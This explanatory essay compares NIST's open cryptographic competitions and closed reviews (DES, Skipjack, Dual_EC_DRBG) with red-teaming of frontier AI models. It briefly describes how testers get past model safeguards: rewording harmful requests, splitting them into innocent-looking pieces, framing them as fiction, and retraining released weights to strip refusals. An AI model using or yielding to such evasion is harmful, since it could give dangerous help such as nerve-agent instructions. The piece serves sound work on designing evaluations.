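# NIST cryptographic competitions as open adversarial evaluation, and what they offer frontier AI red-teaming

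## What is being tested: ciphers, attacks and frontier AI models

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, sets the cryptographic standards that federal agencies use and that much of the internet has adopted. Since 1997, NIST has filled three large gaps in those standards through open competitions. It invites researchers worldwide to submit designs, publishes the designs in full, and gives everyone several years to try to break them. A design that survives can become a standard. Companies that build the most capable AI systems and governments that oversee them now have a testing problem that looks similar. They need to know whether a system will resist determined misuse, and they cannot find out by reading its code.

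### Ciphers, keys, hashes and signatures

Cryptography needs an algorithm, which is a fixed mathematical procedure, and usually a key. The key is a string of bits that the user feeds into the algorithm, so that the same algorithm gives different results for different users. *Guideline for Using Cryptographic Standards in the Federal Government* (Barker, 2020) describes the kinds of algorithm that NIST standardises, four of which matter here.

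A block cipher scrambles data in pieces of a fixed size. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) uses a key to turn 128 bits of readable text into 128 bits of unreadable text, and anyone with the same key can reverse the process. Sender and receiver must therefore share a secret key, which becomes harder to manage as more people communicate. Barker calculates that 1,000 people would need 499,500 keys for every pair to communicate privately.

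Key-establishment schemes ease that problem. Each person usually holds a public key that anyone may see and a mathematically related private key that they keep secret. It should be computationally infeasible to derive the private key from the public one. Two strangers can use such keys to agree on a shared secret even if others are listening, and then switch to a block cipher, which is much faster. Digital signatures also use a key pair. The owner computes the signature from the message and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check it. The check fails if someone has altered the message since it was signed.

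A hash function needs no key. It takes an input of any length and returns a short value of fixed length that serves as a fingerprint of the input. It should be infeasible to work back from the value to an input, or to find two inputs with the same value (a collision). Signature schemes normally sign the hash of a message instead of the message, so a forger who can produce collisions can get a signature on a harmless document and attach it to a harmful one.

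### Key length and brute force

The crudest attack on a cipher is to try every key, which cryptographers call brute force. A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, and on average the attacker hits the right one halfway through. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), the federal cipher from 1977, had a key of only 56 bits, or about 7.2 × 10^16 possibilities. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for about $130,000 that found a DES key in 4.5 days on average, according to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, a short history of the cipher. That works out at roughly 93 billion guesses a second. At the same speed:

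| Key length | Guesses needed on average | Time at 93 billion guesses a second |
|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 2^55, about 3.6 × 10^16 | 4.5 days |
| 128 bits | 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38 | about 5.8 × 10^19 years |

The second key is a little over twice as long as the first, but each of the 72 extra bits doubles the work. Even a machine a million times faster would need about 58 trillion years. NIST made a similar comparison when the government approved AES. In *Commerce Secretary Announces New Standard for Global Information Security*, it calculated that a machine able to find a DES key in one second would take about 149 trillion years to find a 128-bit key.

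So the threat to a modern cipher is a shortcut, and cryptanalysis is the search for shortcuts. Cryptographers measure security in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the work that the best known attack needs. If a design has 128 bits of security, that attack takes about 2^128 operations. Key length sets only an upper limit on this number. Triple DES, which applies DES three times, can have a 168-bit key, but GCN's *NIST goes public to keep federal secrets* (2001) reports that William Burr of NIST put its effective strength at 112 bits against some attacks.

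Because that definition covers only known attacks, the number falls whenever somebody finds a better one. If it falls below the level the designers stated, cryptographers call the attack a break, even if nobody could carry it out. For example, an attack on a 128-bit cipher that takes 2^120 operations is a break. A practical attack is one that somebody could carry out with real computers and realistic access to the target.

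### Why nobody simply proves a cipher secure

One cipher, the one-time pad, does have a complete proof of security. It combines the message with a random key that is as long as the message and never reused, and no amount of computing power can break it. But the two parties must first exchange a secret key as long as all the text they will ever send, which rules it out for most purposes.

If a cipher's key is short, an attacker with enough encrypted material and unlimited time can always break it. Its security therefore depends on there being no fast method of attack, which is a claim about every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. Such claims are among the hardest in computer science to prove. A proof that secure short-key ciphers exist would also prove that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. P ≠ NP alone would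 not prove that such ciphers exist, because it guarantees only that some instances of a problem are hard, and a cipher needs practically every key to be hard to find.

Designers can prove weaker claims, such as that a particular, familiar method of attack fails against their cipher, but this doesn't rule out unfamiliar methods. For many public-key designs, they can also prove that anyone who broke the scheme could solve some well-studied mathematical problem. The scheme's security then depends on that problem being hard, which mathematicians believe mostly because skilled people have looked for a fast solution and failed.

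The remaining evidence is the record of attacks. "There is no quick way to prove an algorithm is secure," Burr told GCN; people need a chance to try to break it. NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard announcement* gives the same reason for the length of the AES competition. A single working attack shows that a design is broken, but a long run of failed attacks shows only that those people did not succeed with the methods and time they had. On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that these weaknesses "have always existed".

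### Kerckhoffs's principle

A cipher that nobody has seriously attacked has no such record, however much its users trust it. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, told a story about this in 1883. During the Russo-Turkish war the French war ministry received an enciphered dispatch on a Sunday, when the head of the cipher office was away. The minister did not know the key, so he asked a staff officer to try without it. The officer had the text in a few hours. (He was, luckily, the minister's son.)

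Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* lists six requirements for a military cipher. The first is that it be undecipherable in practice, if not mathematically, so Kerckhoffs accepted that a proof might be too much to ask. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that only the key should have to stay secret, and the enemy should be able to capture the rest of the system without causing trouble.

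Kerckhoffs's reason was practical. By "the system" he meant the tables, code books and machines that an army must hand out to many people. He argued that even if none of those people were traitors, the enemy could capture the equipment in any engagement where one of them took part. A key, by contrast, is small, and correspondents can change it. The mathematician Claude Shannon later restated the principle as "the enemy knows the system". *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) argues more generally that every secret in a security system is a place where it can fail, so there should be few secrets and they should be easy to replace.

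Attackers can learn a secret design even more easily today, because anyone can buy a modern product and take it apart. NIST's history of DES reports many cases in which reverse engineering or a leak exposed a secret algorithm, and it proved insecure after wide use, including in digital mobile phones and video disc players. These cases are good evidence that secrets do not last in mass-market products, but weaker evidence that secret designs are worse, because a sound cipher that stayed secret would not appear in the record.

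Kerckhoffs's principle requires a system to remain secure if its design is exposed, but it doesn't require the designer to publish it. The separate argument for publishing is that it attracts more and better attackers. These two arguments usually support the same conclusion for ciphers, which makes them easy to conflate, but they can support different conclusions for AI systems.

### What NIST's standards bind

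NIST issues its most formal standards as Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS), which need the approval of the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary's approval of AES in 2001 made it "compulsory and binding" on federal agencies for sensitive, unclassified information, according to NIST's *Announcing Approval of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 197, Advanced Encryption Standard* (2001). Agencies could still use other approved algorithms alongside AES or in place of it, as NIST explained the same week. They must choose from the approved list and, Barker adds, use implementations that have passed validation. A 2002 law removed agency heads' power to waive mandatory standards, though the standards do not apply to national security systems, according to NIST's *FIPS General Information*.

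Organisations outside government don't have to use NIST's standards, but few ignore them. The bodies that write internet protocols and international standards include NIST's algorithms in their own documents. According to NIST's *AES Development*, its validation programme had approved more than 5,700 implementations of AES by 2020. A bad choice by NIST would therefore affect banks and phone makers as well as government offices.

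Cryptographers call a design in one of NIST's competitions a candidate, and NIST drops some candidates after each stage, or evaluation round. The three competitions were these:

- **AES (1997 to 2000), for a block cipher.** The winner was Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen.
- **SHA-3 (2007 to 2012), for a hash function.** The winner was Keccak, from a team of four that again included Daemen.
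- **Post-quantum cryptography (from 2016), for key establishment and signatures that a large quantum computer could not break.** The first winners, in July 2022, were CRYSTALS-Kyber for key establishment and CRYSTALS-Dilithium, FALCON and SPHINCS+ for signatures.

NIST published the first three post-quantum standards on 13 August 2024. Winning designs tend to get new names when they become standards. Kyber, for instance, is now ML-KEM, according to TechRadar's *The first set of standards for post-quantum cryptography have been published*.

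### Frontier models and the two kinds of test

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Its behaviour comes from training rather than from rules its developer writes line by line. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical values, called weights, until the model performs well. Nobody can yet read from the weights everything the model will do, so developers depend on testing, much as cryptographers do. Red-teaming is testing in which people deliberately try to make the system fail or misbehave. The term covers two distinct activities.

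The first is testing safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. The developer may train the model to refuse certain requests, or add filters that screen what users type and what the model answers. Suppose the model must not help anyone make a nerve agent. The tester rewords a request for such help, breaks it into innocent-looking pieces or presents it as fiction, and succeeds if the model gives help it should have withheld.

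A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether the model could give real help towards serious harm. Refusals hide what the model can do, so evaluators often prefer a version without refusal training. They might ask it to find and exploit a software flaw or troubleshoot a failing laboratory procedure, then compare the results with what experts achieve, or with what novices achieve without the model.

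You can infer little about a model's safeguards from a capability test, or about its capabilities from a safeguard test. A model may comply with every request and still be unable to give dangerous help. If a tester gets a nerve agent recipe from a model that should refuse, the safeguard has failed, but it takes a chemist to judge whether the recipe would work. If a developer releases the weights publicly, users can retrain the model until it stops refusing, so a good safeguard score provides little assurance and the capability result matters far more.

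Safeguard testing resembles cryptanalysis more closely than capability evaluation does. Testers attack a defence, and others can often check a successful attack by repeating it. The developer can then try to repair the weakness. Once the repair works, publishing the attack does less harm, at least if it does not also work on other companies' models. A capability evaluation has no defence to repair. Its most convincing result is dangerous output from the model, such as working attack code or a method for making a pathogen more transmissible, and that output remains dangerous even if the developer later changes the model. A reader may be able to learn which steps are difficult from the test questions alone.

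Frontier AI models are harder to test than ciphers. A candidate in a NIST competition is a short, fixed specification with a stated security level, such as 128 bits, and a mathematician can usually check whether an attack beats that level. Frontier models change every few months and have no accepted equivalent of that number, and people disagree about how much help counts as harmful. Kerckhoffs wanted a cipher's security to depend only on its key, a small secret that can be replaced. A model trained to refuse harmful requests has no clear equivalent of a key. Someone who knows exactly how a safeguard works, and has a copy to practise on, can take their time searching for requests that it misses.

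NIST defines a break in advance, publishes the designs, lets anyone attack them, allows years for the work and puts the results on record. Which of these separable steps carry over to AI, and for which of the two kinds of test? At what point does publishing a result itself become harmful?

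## Choosing open or closed review: DES, Skipjack and Dual_EC_DRBG

Anyone who organises a security test must first decide who may see the design and who may attack it. NIST's competitions let everyone do both, but NIST has also approved designs in other ways. It published the DES algorithm, but the designers kept their reasons secret. The government classified the design of Skipjack, a 1990s cipher, and let five outside experts examine it. Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator, appeared in full in a published standard, but nobody organised an attack on it first. The National Security Agency (NSA) designed Skipjack and Dual_EC_DRBG and advised on DES. The NSA protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, so NIST had good reason both to want its advice and to doubt it.

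### DES: a public algorithm with secret reasons

In the early 1970s a banking customer asked IBM for a way to encrypt messages from cash machines, and IBM's design became DES in 1977. Anyone could read the algorithm and attack it, but IBM did not explain how it had chosen the S-boxes, eight lookup tables that each turn six bits into four. DES uses them in all sixteen rounds, and they are its only non-linear part. Without them, an attacker could find the key by solving simultaneous equations, so a hidden flaw in the tables could make the whole cipher insecure.

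Many people suspected such a flaw. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) gave the public a short version of a classified study of allegations that the NSA had improperly involved itself in DES. The NSA's advice on DES was also secret.

Coppersmith, one of the designers, gave the reasons seventeen years after DES became a standard. In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994), he wrote that by 1974 the IBM team knew of the attack now called differential cryptanalysis and had chosen the S-boxes to resist it. In this attack, the attacker gets the target machine to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, and predicts how the difference will change from one cipher round to the next. The prediction is possible because the same key enters both encryptions and cancels out of the difference. If a pair has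 the predicted final difference, it probably followed the predicted path, and the attacker can use it to work out bits of the key.

IBM's rules made those predictions unreliable. For any given difference going into an S-box, at most 8 of the 32 possible input pairs could produce the same difference coming out, so a prediction about one S-box holds at most a quarter of the time. Other rules forced differences to spread into more S-boxes. The best remaining path holds for two rounds with a probability of 35/8192, or about 1 in 234. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who developed the attack independently and published it in the early 1990s, found ways around the first and last few rounds, but the path must still hold for twelve rounds, or six times in a row. The chance of that is about 1 in 234^6, which matches their estimate of 2^47.2 chosen messages.

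Since 2^47.2 is less than the 2^56 possible keys, this is a break of DES. The attack is impractical because the target's machine would have to encrypt more than a million gigabytes of text chosen by the attacker.

Coppersmith was defending his own work long after the event, and outsiders have only his word for the date and the motive. They can check whether the S-boxes follow the rules, because the S-boxes are public, and researchers had worked out several of the rules from the tables alone. So there is good evidence that a closed team protected DES against an attack that the open literature did not describe until about sixteen years later.

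The same team did less well against linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui developed in the early 1990s and which exploits places where the cipher is close to linear. It needs less text than differential cryptanalysis, and the attacker doesn't have to choose the text. One of IBM's rules gave some protection, but Coppersmith acknowledged that a stronger version would have been more useful. As far as he could recall, the stronger version had not been among the criteria.

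After discussions with the NSA, IBM had kept its design rules secret because publishing them would have revealed differential cryptanalysis, which worked against many other ciphers. According to Coppersmith, disclosure would have weakened an American advantage in cryptography. The secrecy harmed designers elsewhere. Between 1988 and 1990, researchers used related methods to attack versions of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT, whose designers could not have read about the danger.

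The suspicion about the key length was better founded. In *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a review by the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology that NIST commissioned after the Dual_EC_DRBG affair, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten wrote that the NSA had advocated cutting the key from 64 bits to 56. Felten knew of no technical justification, since the shorter key made DES no faster, and NIST had no written record of the decision. In the same review, Steven Lipner of Microsoft thought that a shorter key had made the cipher easier to build in the hardware of the day. He also pointed out that Lucifer, the IBM cipher that DES came from, had a 128-bit key but would have offered much less than 56 bits of security against anyone who knew differential cryptanalysis.

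So DES probably came out of closed review with better tables but a key that was weaker because it was eight bits shorter. On average, the DES-cracking machine of 1998 needed 4.5 days to find a 56-bit key and would have needed a little over three years to find a 64-bit one.

### Skipjack: five experts and a classified cipher

In April 1993 the White House announced a plan to give the public strong encryption that the police could still decrypt with a court order. Tamper-resistant Clipper chips would encrypt calls with an algorithm called Skipjack, and two escrow agents would each hold half of every chip's key. The NSA had designed Skipjack and classified it as secret. The President promised that respected outsiders would examine the algorithm and report publicly. NIST invited eleven people, who would have to obtain a security clearance and keep the details to themselves, and six declined.

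According to *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993), the other five met for three days in June at a research centre that worked for the government. Skipjack's designer explained the whole algorithm, the reason for each feature and the history of the design, and the head of the NSA's own evaluation team described its attempts to break the cipher. The reviewers then worked separately for about four weeks. Dorothy Denning ran statistical tests on an NSA supercomputer, which NSA staff helped to program, and studied whether differential cryptanalysis would work. Stephen Kent compared Skipjack with NSA ciphers that protected classified material. The reviewers met for three more days in July and published their report 37 days after the first meeting.

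They reached three conclusions:

- **Brute force.** Skipjack's 80-bit key is 24 bits longer than that of DES. If the cost of computing halved every eighteen months, it would take 36 years for breaking Skipjack to become as cheap as breaking DES was in 1993.
- **Shortcuts.** There was "no significant risk" that anyone could break the cipher by a faster method.
- **Secrecy.** Skipjack would remain secure if its design became public. The government needed to keep it secret because other people could otherwise build compatible devices without the police access, and because the design would reveal techniques used in classified ciphers.

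In effect, the third conclusion was that Skipjack followed Kerckhoffs's principle, even though outsiders could not read the algorithm. The reviewers had assumed throughout that the attacker knew it.

The five reviewers acknowledged that they could do little in the time they had. A full evaluation would have taken "many man-years of effort", so they concentrated on reviewing the NSA's process. They found it impressive, and reported that dozens of people had tried to break Skipjack, many of them for at least a year. But they were mostly judging the quality of the NSA's attacks from the NSA's own description of them. Some of the reviewers also had ties to the project. David Maher worked for AT&T on a telephone that would use the chip, and Walter Tuchman had helped to develop DES at IBM.

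The government declassified Skipjack on 24 June 1998. Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) report in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-4XOR* that they wrote up their first observations the next day, after several hours of work. By 1999, three of them had an attack on 31 of Skipjack's 32 rounds, which Biham, Biryukov and Shamir (2005) set out in full in *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials*.

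Biham and colleagues looked for a difference that can never occur, whereas ordinary differential cryptanalysis looks for differences that occur unusually often. Skipjack divides its data into four 16-bit words. If two inputs to the fifth cipher round differ only in the second word, then after 24 cipher rounds the results cannot differ only in the first word. The attacker can therefore rule out any guessed key that would produce such a result. By ruling out about seven-eighths of the keys and trying the rest, Biham and colleagues reduced the work to about 2^78 steps, a quarter of what brute force takes.

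The method fails when the last cipher round is added. Each pair of messages then rules out only about 2^16 keys, and finding those keys takes at least 2,000 times as much work as trying them.

The attack therefore did not refute the five reviewers' claim that nobody would find a shortcut against Skipjack, because it worked only on a slightly shorter version of the cipher. But it showed that Skipjack's security margin was at most one of its 32 rounds, whereas the 1993 report had given only a verdict. Someone deciding whether to rely on Skipjack for thirty years would have wanted to know that margin, because attacks tend to improve.

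It is harder to say whether the thin margin was a mistake. The NSA may have known exactly how many cipher rounds an 80-bit key justified and seen no reason to slow the cipher down with more, or it may have been lucky. According to *Impossible differential cryptanalysis*, an encyclopedia article, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier speculated that the NSA had not known of the technique. Biham and colleagues also found that removing three of Skipjack's 320 exclusive-or operations (a simple way of combining bits) left a cipher that a personal computer could break in seconds. This is weak evidence about the security of the real cipher, which includes those operations.

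### Dual_EC_DRBG: public warnings that changed little

Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, so computers need a source of random-looking bits. Someone who can predict those bits can work out the keys and read the messages, however good the cipher is. The NSA supplied Dual_EC_DRBG, one of four generators in a standard that NIST published in 2006.

Dual_EC_DRBG uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them together. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working back from the result to the number is infeasible. The generator has two fixed public points, *P* and *Q*, and a secret number *s* that changes at every step. It calculates *sQ* and releases most of that point's first coordinate as output. It also calculates *sP*, which gives the next value of *s*.

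There is always some number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. Nobody can find it from the two points, but a person who chose *d* first and calculated *P* from it would know it. That person could take an output, recover *sQ* and multiply by *d*:

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

This gives the next secret number and therefore every later output. The generator withholds some bits of each coordinate, but only 16 of 256 on the smallest curve, so the attacker has at most 65,536 possibilities to test.

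Researchers noticed the possible trapdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG in 2005, before NIST published the standard. In 2006 others showed that its output was slightly biased, which should have disqualified it as a random number generator. Holding back more bits of the output would have removed the bias and closed the trapdoor. With 100 bits missing, for instance, an attacker would have to test 2^100 possibilities. The NSA told NIST that this change was unnecessary, and NIST accepted that.

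NIST added a procedure for users to generate their own points and prove that they knew no trapdoor. But the standard recommended the NSA's points, and products had to include them to pass NIST's validation. Kelsey (2015), who worked on the standard at NIST, said in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* that nobody seemed to have ever used the alternative.

The warning reached a wider public in 2007, when Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson demonstrated how the trapdoor would work and Schneier wrote about it in *Wired*. NIST replied that it had no evidence anyone knew the secret numbers, and so had "no plans to withdraw the algorithm at this time". More than 50 validated products eventually included the algorithm, and some versions of RSA's widely sold programming library used it by default.

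In September 2013 newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* summarised the reports as claiming that the NSA had used its influence over NIST to put a back door into Dual_EC_DRBG. One leaked document described a programme to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems". Within days NIST advised everyone to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG and reopened the standard for comment. By 2015 it was removing the algorithm.

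Nobody has shown publicly that the NSA kept *d*. Felten thought a trapdoor "highly likely", while Lipner saw no clear sign of deliberate sabotage in the history NIST presented. Approving the algorithm was wrong in either case. NIST staff told the reviewers that they had asked whether there was a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether to approve an algorithm that could have one.

Open publication let outsiders find both flaws early and without inside information, but NIST had no procedure that obliged it to act on their findings. According to Kelsey, NIST lacked people who understood elliptic curves and relied on the NSA. Kelsey also said that the small editing committee ignored or played down outside comments, that one of its members championed the algorithm and wanted existing products to comply, and that NIST kept poor records of what it had decided and why. Lipner added that NIST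 had taken much of the text from a financial-industry standard whose drafts were available only to members or for a fee, which kept many potential critics away.

### The 2014 review and NIST's new rules

NIST's director asked the agency's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology to investigate, and the committee recruited seven outside experts. They held two conference calls and one full-day meeting before most of them submitted their reports in June 2014. NIST answered their questions freely, but the NSA did not attend the main meeting and had to clear its correspondence with NIST before the experts could see it. This restriction made the inquiry a little like the Skipjack review, though the experts could publish all their conclusions.

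The committee recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, use open competitions where appropriate, and put itself in a position to reject the NSA's advice. It did not recommend doing without that advice, which the law required NIST to seek. Felten credited the NSA with improving the DES S-boxes and an early NIST hash function, and Lipner thought it would be shortsighted not to consult an agency with so much expertise.

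By then the doubt had spread to standards with no known flaw. NIST recommends fifteen elliptic curves for digital signatures, and the NSA had chosen the starting values, or seeds, that generated some of them. Felten observed that if one curve in a million had a weakness known only to the NSA, the agency could have tried about a million seeds until it found one. Nobody has found such a weakness, but Felten still advised NIST to generate new curves by a public process, because NIST could not prove that the NSA had not searched for a weak curve in this way.

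In NISTIR 7977, its description of how it develops cryptographic standards, NIST (2016) committed itself to rules that answer several of these failures:

- Designers must explain where the constants in a new algorithm come from.
- NIST will publicly acknowledge any significant contribution by the NSA, even when the law prevents it from naming individuals.
- NIST will publish and answer the comments it requests on a draft. People get at least 90 days to comment on a new Federal Information Processing Standard, and at least 30 on less formal guidelines.
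- NIST will review every such standard at least once in five years.

The first rule would have exposed the problem with *P* and *Q*, and the third would have forced NIST to answer the warnings publicly. NIST could still have given the wrong answer, because it makes the final decision. Its technical staff also still meet with the NSA's every month, and it promises only a "meaningful summary" of important comments that it cannot legally release. Kelsey told an audience of cryptographers that such changes might help but mostly were not enough. He put more weight on independent expertise and a change of culture at NIST.

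The dispute has continued into post-quantum cryptography. In 2022 the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein, who had worked on several of the candidates, sued NIST for records of its work with the NSA on the new standards. In 2023 he argued publicly that NIST had overstated the security of the smallest version of Kyber by multiplying two figures for attack effort that it should have added. Dustin Moody, who leads the project at NIST, replied that the agency disagreed with the analysis and that experts could reasonably differ. Because the design and the estimates are public, other cryptographers can at least check the arithmetic, though not the private conversations between NIST and the NSA.

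### Quality, trust and speed

| | Technical quality | Trust | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DES** | Strong tables, short key | Suspicion of a trapdoor for at least 17 years | About three years from IBM's design to the standard |
| **Skipjack** | Full cipher unbroken, thin security margin | Little, though people objected mainly to police access | Five weeks of outside review, after about six years inside the NSA |
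| **Dual_EC_DRBG** | Biased, probably with a trapdoor | Damage to NIST's other standards too | About three years from proposal to standard, and seven more until NIST advised against it |

Closed review has a respectable record on technical quality. The NSA's experts were ahead of the open literature in the 1970s, and the agency's Skipjack was a sound cipher. But outsiders had no way to tell the good cases from the bad one, Dual_EC_DRBG. Both it and DES contained unexplained numbers that an intelligence agency vouched for. The numbers made DES stronger and probably made Dual_EC_DRBG worthless, but it took leaks or decades for outsiders to find that out.

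An organised open attack takes longer. NIST spent almost five years, from January 1997 to November 2001, on AES, the replacement for DES, and insisted that the algorithm be unclassified and publicly disclosed. Most of the work behind the shorter Skipjack review had been done earlier and in secret. A small panel of cleared experts judging dangerous AI capabilities for a government would face the same difficulty, since five people with five weeks can do little more than check the developer's own testing.

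## Writing the call: saying in advance what counts as a break

No rule obliged NIST to act on the warnings about Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST does set such rules at the start of its competitions, in a call for submissions, which is a public notice of what designers must send in and how NIST will judge it.

Nobody can refute the bare statement that a scheme is secure, so a well-written call makes designers commit to claims that an attack could disprove. For example, they might claim that an attacker who can obtain up to 2^64 decryptions must still do at least as much work as someone searching for an AES-128 key. An attack that stayed within that limit and took less work would prove them wrong.

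### What designers had to send in

NIST asked for much the same package in all three competitions, starting with a written specification complete enough for a stranger to implement the algorithm from it. Under NIST's *Minimum Acceptability Requirements* for the post-quantum competition, designers also had to give concrete values for every setting on which the claimed security depended. Otherwise a designer could answer any attack by saying the setting should have been higher.

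Designers also supplied reference code and test values, which are sample inputs with their correct outputs. If an attacker's program reproduces the test values, the attacker knows the program implements the real candidate, and the designers can't dismiss the attack as a misreading of the specification.

They then had to state how much security they claimed for each version and analyse it against the attacks they knew of. For instance, the Kyber team's specification (CRYSTALS, 2021) analysed two general attacks on the underlying mathematical problem and gave a tentative count of the logic gates needed for an attack. Outsiders can build on this analysis instead of starting their own from scratch, and they can see which estimates to try to disprove.

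The last item was intellectual property. NIST wanted AES to be royalty-free worldwide, and post-quantum designers had to give up their rights or sign statements about licensing. Such statements bind only those who sign them, and outsiders held patents that might have covered Kyber. NIST warned that it might choose a rival, NTRU, if it could not get licences by the end of 2022. On 30 November, Moody (2022) confirmed in *Parameter selection for the selected algorithms* that all parties had signed.

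| | AES (1997) | SHA-3 (2007) | Post-quantum (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Object** | Block cipher with 128-bit blocks and keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits | Hash function with outputs of 224, 256, 384 and 512 bits | Public-key encryption, key establishment or signatures |
| **Security claim** | The designers' stated strength, normally that of trying every key | For an *n*-bit output, about 2^(*n*/2) work to find a collision and 2^*n* to find an input | At least as hard to break as a named AES or SHA task |
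| **Ranking of criteria** | Security, cost, then algorithm and implementation characteristics | The same | The same |

"Cost" covered speed, memory and, for AES, licensing. The third criterion included simplicity and how well a design suited different hardware. Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (2001) explain in *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* that these two criteria overlapped so much in practice that NIST merged them into a single secondary group. NIST also considered giving each AES finalist a numerical score, but people disagreed about the weights, and a formula introduced that late would have looked unfair. So NIST compared the unbroken candidates by judgement. In the post-quantum call, it wrote that the process "should not be treated as a competition", because it might be unable to justify calling one candidate better than another.

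### What the attacker is allowed to do

The amount of work an attack takes means little unless we know what the attacker had access to. A known-plaintext attacker has some messages together with their encrypted forms. A chosen-plaintext attacker can also pick the messages, as in the differential attack on DES. A chosen-ciphertext attacker can also submit made-up ciphertexts and see what they decrypt to. Real attackers can get some of this information from a server that reacts differently to valid and invalid messages.

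NIST chose a security definition called IND-CCA2 for general-purpose post-quantum encryption and key establishment. In the version for key establishment, the attacker receives a ciphertext and a string of bits, and must say whether the string is the key hidden in the ciphertext or random noise. Before answering, the attacker may request the decryption of any other ciphertext, choosing each request based on earlier answers. The scheme fails if the attacker can do noticeably better than guessing. For signatures, the attacker may collect signatures on messages of their choice, and wins by forging a signature on any new message, even a meaningless one.

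NIST told designers to assume at most 2^64 such requests. A machine that answered a million a second would need about 585,000 years to answer them all. According to NIST's *Security (Evaluation Criteria)*, each definition is "a statement of what NIST will consider to be a relevant attack". Designers did not have to prove that their submissions met the definitions.

Under rules this generous to the attacker, a break can be real and useless at once. Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (1999), in *Status Report on the First Round of the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, list several attacks on AES candidates:

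- **LOKI97.** The attack takes about 2^56 known or chosen plaintexts, which is more than a billion gigabytes of text under one key.
- **MAGENTA.** One attack needs only 2^33 known plaintexts, or 137 gigabytes, but then takes 2^97 steps. At the speed of the 1998 DES-cracking machine, that would last about 54 billion years.
- **FROG.** About one key in a billion is weak, and finding a weak key takes about 2^56 work. An attacker who didn't care whose messages they read could try a billion users in turn, for a total of about 2^86.

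All three ciphers had to be at least as strong as a 128-bit key, so these attacks break them by a wide margin, although nobody could have carried out the attacks in 1999. NIST was right to take them seriously, because designers who overestimate their cipher's strength by a factor of two billion, as MAGENTA's did, have misunderstood something about it, and later attackers may exploit the same misunderstanding with less computation.

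Small improvements also add up. Bernstein (2026), in *Understanding lattice risks*, recalls a 2010 proposal for encryption based on 256-dimensional lattices, which its designers expected to take about 2^150 operations to break. That estimate fell a few bits at a time over many papers, and designers now use far larger lattices.

### Five categories tied to AES and SHA

The key length of a block cipher provides an obvious threshold for a break. Public-key schemes have no equivalent, because attackers exploit their mathematical structure instead of trying every key. NIST first drafted five security levels, with separate figures for ordinary and quantum computers. Commenters found the quantum figures confusing. In October, Perlner (2016) conceded in *NIST request for feedback on measurement of security strengths* that NIST had defined them "a little oddly" and asked for advice before NIST fixed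 the rules.

In the final call, NIST stopped specifying security levels in precise bits and instead named five reference tasks, one for each security category. To qualify for a category, a scheme must be at least about as hard to break as that category's task is to carry out.

| Category | Reference task | Classical gates | Quantum gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find an AES-128 key | 2^143 | 2^170 / MAXDEPTH |
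| 2 | Find a SHA3-256 collision | 2^146 | – |
| 3 | Find an AES-192 key | 2^207 | 2^233 / MAXDEPTH |
| 4 | Find a SHA3-384 collision | 2^210 | – |
| 5 | Find an AES-256 key | 2^272 | 2^298 / MAXDEPTH |

A gate is an elementary logical operation on one or two bits. The AES-128 figure is 2^143 because there are 2^128 possible keys and testing each one takes about 2^15 gates.

MAXDEPTH is the number of steps a quantum computer can perform one after another. This limit matters because Grover's algorithm, the best quantum method for key search, saves work only over a long unbroken run. If attackers split the search among many machines to finish sooner, they lose much of the saving. NIST suggested values from 2^40 to 2^96. The lowest is about the number of steps that a quantum computer of the kind then planned might perform in a year. At that value, finding an AES-128 key takes 2^130 quantum gates.

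Tying each category to a task keeps the comparison roughly valid as computers become cheaper, because both the attack and the reference task usually become easier to run. But the comparison requires a common unit, and NIST did not settle on one. It required that attacks take as many resources as the reference task by every measure that it "deems to be potentially relevant to practical security", and left the list of measures open.

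### Weakened targets

An attacker who gets halfway to breaking a full-strength design may have nothing to publish. Weakened versions of the design let attackers show partial progress and let everyone else see how fast attacks are improving.

Researchers usually attack versions of a block cipher with some of its cipher rounds removed. During the first AES evaluation round, they attacked six-round versions of CRYPTON and DFC, and nine- and ten-round versions of E2. Such results help measure a cipher's security margin. Nechvatal and colleagues put the margin at 20 per cent for a cipher that has twelve rounds and needs ten to resist known attacks. On the same scale, Skipjack's margin was about 3 per cent at most. People disagreed about how to find the minimum number of rounds a cipher needs. One proposal combined published attacks with educated guesses and then added two rounds for safety, which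 others thought arbitrary.

In its call for SHA-3 submissions, NIST invited designers to include an adjustable setting, such as the number of rounds, and to say at what value they expected attacks to become practical. If a design had no such setting, NIST asked for a weakened version for analysts to attack, where possible.

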